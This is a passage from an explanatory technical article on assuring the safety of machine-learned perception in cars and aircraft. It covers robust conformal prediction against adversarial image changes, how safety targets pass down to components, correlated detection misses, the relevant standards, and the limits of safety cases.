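An attacker can search for small alterations that make the system fail on an ordinary image. The system may give the altered image a wrong label with high confidence, so selective prediction accepts it. Altered images are also not exchangeable with the calibration images, so the conformal guarantee no longer applies. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski show in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) that coverage can drop drastically under changes too small to see.

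Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for alterations up to a chosen size $r$. The usual approach asks, for each label, what the lowest nonconformity score would be on any image within $r$ of the one received:

$$C_r(\tilde x) = \Bigl\{\,y : \min_{\lVert x' - \tilde x\rVert \le r} s(x', y) \le \hat q\,\Bigr\}$$

The original image is one of the candidates $x'$, so if its ordinary set contains the true label, the robust set for the altered image $\tilde x$ does too. Coverage therefore stays at $1-\alpha$ or above.

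This protection requires larger sets. In the earlier example, the threshold was 0.93, and softmax probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 gave the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. Suppose an alteration of size $r$ can change any score by at most 0.05. The method must then include every label with a score of up to 0.98, which means a probability of at least 0.02. This adds "static object", so the set no longer rules anything out.

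Finding the minimum exactly is usually infeasible, so methods use a guaranteed lower limit. Formal verifiers can supply one, but only for simpler models and small alterations, as Zargarbashi and colleagues note. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks designed to limit how fast their outputs can change. It also gives a way to keep the ordinary small sets and calculate how far an attack could reduce their coverage. Gendler and colleagues introduced randomized smoothing for this purpose in 2022, and it works with any network. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that later methods made the sets significantly smaller.

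Smoothing-based methods generally need many noisy copies of each image, but Zargarbashi and colleagues need only one. They add noise once to every calibration image and once to each new image, then run ordinary conformal prediction at a higher coverage $1-\alpha'$. By the same worst-case argument as in Cohen and colleagues' proof, coverage under attack is at least $1-\alpha$ if

$$1-\alpha' = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

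For a target of 90% and $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives:

| Largest alteration $r$ | Coverage to calibrate for | Fewest calibration images for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 26 |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 88 |
| 1.0 | 99.95% | about 1,900 |

More noise reduces the required coverage but makes the images harder to classify, which also enlarges the sets. On ImageNet, the sets were about as small as those of a leading method that needs at least 70 to 110 noisy copies per image.

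Engineers need many more calibration images when errors must be rare. If at most 1 set in 10,000 may omit the true label and $r$ equals $\sigma$, they have to calibrate for about 1 omission in 840,000, and they need at least that many exchangeable images to get a finite threshold.

This guarantee is still marginal. It also averages over the noise, so it holds only if the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that an attacker can break the coverage if the noise is fixed. As with certified radii, someone who puts an object in front of the camera can easily exceed any $r$ in the table.

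Some attackers may try to enlarge prediction sets instead of causing a wrong label. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies alterations that make the sets as large as possible. The true label stays in the set, so coverage holds, but the car may spend most of its time in fallback. Robust sets offer no protection against this, and because they are already larger, the attacker needs to enlarge them less to cause fallback.

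## What must a safety argument for learned perception contain?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the braking system, it must connect possible injuries to quantities that engineers can measure, usually through a chain of six links.

1. Engineers identify the hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or brake hard on a motorway for no reason.
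2. They set an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum number of collisions per kilometre.
3. They divide that allowance among the components, which gives perception a target.
4. They measure how well the perception system performs against the target.
5. They add run-time measures, such as rejecting uncertain outputs, and work out how much risk those remove and add.
6. They monitor the system in service to check whether the earlier steps were right.

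Suppose the limit is one pedestrian collision per 100 million kilometres, and a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 10,000 kilometres. The car has 10,000 of these encounters in 100 million kilometres and can fail in at most one. If the engineers reserve half of this allowance for failures in the brakes, the planning software and everything else, perception can fail in at most 1 encounter in 20,000.

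This target applies to each encounter rather than to each frame or box. The network fails if it never detects a pedestrian, but not if it corrects a miss in time. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car at 30 km/h that misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss almost certainly has no effect on safety, yet common measures count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) proposed using hazard analysis to determine how much uncertainty is tolerable in each driving situation.

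### A target for airport signs

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the chain for an aircraft. A camera films the ground ahead as the aircraft taxis, and a network detects "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn the crew before they enter a restricted area.

The pilots are already watching for signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows about once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the component failures that could cause it, divides this allowance among the parts of the system. Pai takes an allowance of 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights from an earlier study. An average flight passes two such signs, so the figure is halved and the network must miss a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

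The next step is to calculate how many images the network gets. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres in the three seconds assumed for the pilot to react and another 20 metres while braking. If the network can detect a sign from at most 85 metres, about 1.2 seconds remain for detection, for which the earlier study allows 12 images.

The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it misses a sign that the network overlooks in 7 or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in one image and misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

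$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at $p = 0.124$. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 10% per image, which gives about 0.5 in 10,000. He calculates that engineers need 26,393 independent test images to estimate the per-image rate to within 1.2 percentage points with 99.9% confidence.

The target allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten, which seems mild for an aircraft. It is mild because the pilot is still the main safeguard and Pai leaves the system's automatic braking function out of the analysis. He also leaves out false detections in single images, which he says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

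Werling and colleagues give a similar example for cars. A lane-keeping system that jerked the wheel hard could overwhelm any driver, so a simple limiter caps the steering force. Drivers can usually correct the gentler errors that remain, so one failure in 1,000 hours might be acceptable. About 3,000 hours of driving without a failure would be enough to demonstrate that rate. This reasoning doesn't apply to a car that lets its driver look away from the road, because no one is ready to correct the error.

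### Why frame-level scores do not simply multiply

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the car brakes if any of three frames shows the pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the car fails with probability

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or 1.25 in 10,000, which would meet Pai's target. If the same cause blinds all three frames, such as a low sun, the car fails in 5% of encounters, 250 times the target. The frame-level miss rate is 5% in both cases, so it can't show which one applies.

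Even a rare shared cause can account for most failures. If the sun hides the pedestrian from all three frames in 1 encounter in 100, the failure rate is about 1%, which is 50 times the target. To meet the target, shared causes must be rarer than about 0.75 in 10,000, because independent misses account for the other 1.25. By the zero-failure bound, showing this directly takes about 40,000 independent encounters without a joint miss. Testing the whole target directly takes only about 15,000, so splitting the claim doesn't reduce the data needed unless the engineers have other evidence against shared causes.

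Pai acknowledges that the images in a sequence are correlated, so his formula's assumption of independence fails. He argues that he uses the formula only to set requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated data. That is reasonable, but meeting the 10% requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. A network could meet it even if low sun hid the sign in all 12 images in 1% of taxi operations. Pai also says that the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, but this is true only if misses are independent. The aircraft's safety depends on the limit of 2 in 10,000 for the whole sign, which engineers would have to test separately.

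### Combining conditions by how often they occur

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that published safety cases tend to leave out the link between the network's performance and the vehicle's safety. One template included sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them. The template did not show how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

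Their own template fills this gap with arithmetic. For each dangerous driving scenario $i$, engineers describe the sequences of perception errors that could cause a crash. For a car waiting to turn left, this might be several frames in which the network misses an oncoming vehicle. The probability of a crash caused by perception is then at most

$$r + \sum_i e_i\, c_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, m_{ij}.$$

Here $e_i$ is how often scenario $i$ occurs, and $c_i$ is the chance that a dangerous error sequence in that scenario ends in a crash. Engineers can set $c_i$ to 1 to be cautious. $w_{ij}$ is the share of the scenario's cases that occur in condition $j$, such as fog, and $m_{ij}$ is the chance of such a sequence in those cases. The term $r$ stands for everything the list of scenarios leaves out.

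The table applies the inner sum to the braking system, with invented figures.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Chance of a dangerous error sequence | Contribution per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 |
| Night | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |
| Fog | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.18 |

Fog accounts for only 1% of the encounters but 85% of the risk. Halving the error rate on clear days would lower the total risk by less than 4%. The total also depends on how often each condition occurs, so those frequencies are part of the claim and need evidence too. Salay and colleagues suggest sources such as weather bureaus and vehicle sales statistics.

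How single-frame error rates combine over a sequence also depends on the condition causing the errors. Salay and colleagues consider a car whose position the network repeatedly misjudges, so that it gets the car's speed wrong. They treat the errors as independent if rain causes them, but errors caused by the car's reflective paint persist from frame to frame, so multiplying the single-frame rates would be wrong.

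The formula's inputs are weaker than they look. For the residual $r$, Salay and colleagues mention an NHTSA list of crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% uncovered. They point out that this assumes human crash data apply to automated cars. That is a large assumption, because a network can make errors that human drivers rarely make. They add the same kind of margin to measured error rates as Salvi and colleagues do. This margin is too small when a test has no errors, because it is then zero. If each of the three rates in the table has a 95% upper limit, all three limits are guaranteed to hold together only 85% of the time.

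Real data can leave important conditions almost empty. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate performance separately in each. They start every situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the estimated success rate and its uncertainty are

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad u = \frac{2}{n+2}.$$

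They tested this on a detector trained on BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The table shows how many of the pictured people the detector found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
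| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.08 |

The detector missed 17 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which the precise-looking pooled figure does not show. Those 22 cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Even if they were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, and people in the same image are not independent. The test set contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it.

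When Herd and colleagues combined the situations by frequency, the average was again 65%, but its uncertainty was about 21 times that of the pooled estimate. Engineers can use the separate estimates to decide whether to improve the network, collect more data or exclude a condition from the operational design domain. The network found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn and dusk, so excluding that condition seems the obvious choice until better evidence is available.

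The method needs reliable information about the conditions. Herd and colleagues simulated a system that misjudges the weather by assigning some clear-day results to the fog situation, and the estimate for fog became too optimistic. The basic method also multiplies the probabilities of separate conditions as if they were independent. If 1% of driving is in fog and 8% is at dawn or dusk, the calculated share for both together is 0.08%. But fog often forms around dawn, so the true share may be several times higher.

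### What each kind of evidence can support

The methods described in earlier sections enter the chain at different places, and none of them supports the whole of it.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | What the safety case still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | One design performs better than another on this data, or a design is clearly unsuitable | The error rate in the operational design domain |
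| Conformal or risk-control guarantee | A named kind of error stays below a limit, for data like the calibration data | Operating data are similar, the units are independent, and the named error is the one that causes harm |
| Run-time monitor | The system notices stated conditions in which perception is unreliable | The monitor's miss rate, its warning time and a safe fallback |
| Redundant sensors | One sensor's miss need not become the car's miss | The rate at which the sensors fail together |
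| Formal proof | An output property holds for every input in a region, or a controller is safe if perception meets its contract | Real inputs lie in that region, or the perception system meets the contract |
| Field data | The deployed system has caused harm below a stated rate | The record applies to the current software and the new conditions |

An uncertainty estimate reduces risk only through what the system does with it. Willers and colleagues call reliable confidence information vital to a safety argument because it lets a car rely more on another sensor, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand over to a driver. Each of these responses can also fail.

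Suppose the network is wrong in 1% of encounters, and selective prediction rejects 90% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones. Every rejection starts a fallback, which itself fails 1% of the time. Per 10,000 encounters, the system then acts on 10 wrong outputs. The fallback also fails about six times, about once after a wrong output is rejected and five times after a correct one is. Needless rejections therefore cause almost a third of the failures, but a table of selective risks would not show them. A stricter threshold would let fewer wrong outputs through but cause more fallback failures after needless rejections, so past some point it makes the car less safe.

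A safety case needs a target for useful outputs as well as one for errors. When Patel and Jung moved lidar thresholds to new conditions, the thresholds met a 1% limit only by rejecting most correct detections. The Tesla investigation concerns how much time a monitor leaves the driver to react, which the monitor's error rate would not measure.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main international standard for electronic systems in cars, deals with malfunctions. Werling and colleagues explain that engineers following it assume the specified function is safe and are expected to correct every error they find. This works for a faulty circuit or a software bug, but not for a detector, which will always miss some pedestrians even after thorough testing and improvement.

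ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its perception or decisions are not good enough. Developers must show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and monitor vehicles in the field for new risks, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). The paper also contrasts the standard's notion of risk with that of machine learning. Ordinary training gives every example the same weight, whereas safety engineers calculate risk by multiplying how often an event occurs by how severe it is.

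A newer specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies parts of it to a learned object detector. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the vehicle's acceptable risk into a target for the network. ISO 21448 suggests making that conversion for self-driving cars, but Werling and colleagues consider it vague about how. Manufacturers of these cars are therefore largely left to work out the conversion, which is the hardest step in the argument, themselves.

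UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists topics that the argument must address, including machine learning, and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum accident rate for the vehicle or a maximum error rate for the detector. The AMLAS guidance, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, focuses on the learned component. Developers build part of the argument at each of its six stages, which run from defining the component's role and safety requirements, through data, training and verification, to deployment. AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as its starting point, so it relies on a sound hazard analysis.

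Aviation regulators are still writing rules for learned components. For conventional aircraft software, they require a more rigorous development process when a failure would have worse consequences, and they apply numerical failure-rate targets only to hardware. Pai expects learned components to need both a rigorous development process and numerical targets.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The agency wants evidence that a system works safely within its declared operating domain, that the data are representative, and that test results link to the aircraft's safety assessment. It also asks how operators will detect declining performance after deployment. On 3 June 2026, it published a proposed third issue of its AI Concept Paper, which is separate guidance.

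None of this is a finished approval route yet. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) reports that public comments on the November proposal closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

The industry standard for developing and assuring learned components, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. In August 2025, SAE International & EUROCAE (2025), which are writing it, were aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and gives mid-2027 as the target for the accompanying use cases.

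### Field record or argument first?

Some people give the most weight to crash records. A crash count includes causes that nobody thought of, and it does not depend on whether three sensors fail independently. Outsiders can also check it, as the IIHS did for Waymo. Waymo's record now shows far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, so it is hard to argue that a well-written safety argument would be better evidence about that fleet.

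Those who require a structured argument before release reply that the first car to drive without supervision has no such record. Collecting one exposes the public to whatever risk the system has, and each new release raises the question again. Werling and colleagues' framework for BMW is one attempt to avoid this problem by measuring the parts of a system before release.

Shadow mode lies between the two positions. The new network runs in cars on the road without controlling them, so its errors hurt no one. Herd and colleagues propose using data collected this way to update their estimates for each situation. When the situation is uncertain, they divide each result between the possible situations in proportion to their probability. If the probability of rain is 80%, for example, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in rain and 0.2 of a miss in dry weather.

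In shadow mode, the network runs on the road but does not control the car. This provides realistic images without the risk of letting the network drive, but somebody still has to find out what it missed. Shadow mode also cannot show how the car's own braking or steering would have changed the scene. Herd and colleagues accept that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is usually unavailable, and that industry combines numbers for some components with qualitative reasoning for the rest.

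Before release, the case for safety has to rest mainly on argument, because there is no field data yet. After release, field data should be able to show that the argument is wrong. Suppose a safety case assumes that the camera and lidar miss the same pedestrian in at most 1 encounter in 100,000. If annotators find eight joint misses in recordings of the first 100,000 encounters, the assumption is almost certainly false, even if no pedestrian was hurt. UL 4600 calls for developers to define measurements of this kind, which can show that a claim in the safety case is wrong before crash statistics do.

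### Can a safety case persuade without being true?

The company that wants approval for a product usually writes its safety case. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommended that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

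The best-known example is a British military Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft type had a safety case. In the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk, but those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. An independent adviser had taken part, so outside review alone is not enough to prevent such failures.

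A safety argument for learned perception can make weak evidence look strong in many ways. A selective risk of 0.1%, for example, doesn't count pedestrians the detector missed, so it can sound more reassuring than it should. Claims can also be too vague to be proved false. Salay and colleagues quote one from the safety case framework of Aurora, a developer of automated driving systems, which states that the "systems engineering process is appropriate for safety critical design".

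Defenders reply that these are faults of badly written cases, and that without a written argument the same assumptions would exist but nobody could inspect them. Salay and colleagues follow John Rushby's proposal to make the internal steps of a case strictly deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims at the bottom are true. Judgements that go beyond the data, such as generalising from a test set to the road, may appear only at the bottom, where reviewers can find them. Other researchers ask authors to search for defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false.

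Pai's paper lists the correlation between images as a threat to its own argument, so a reader can calculate what happens when low sun hides a sign throughout the approach. A case that gave only the 10% requirement and a passing test result would have hidden the problem. But writing down a defeater does not answer it, so someone with the authority to delay the release still has to insist on the 15,000 taxi operations, or on other evidence that such joint misses are rare enough.
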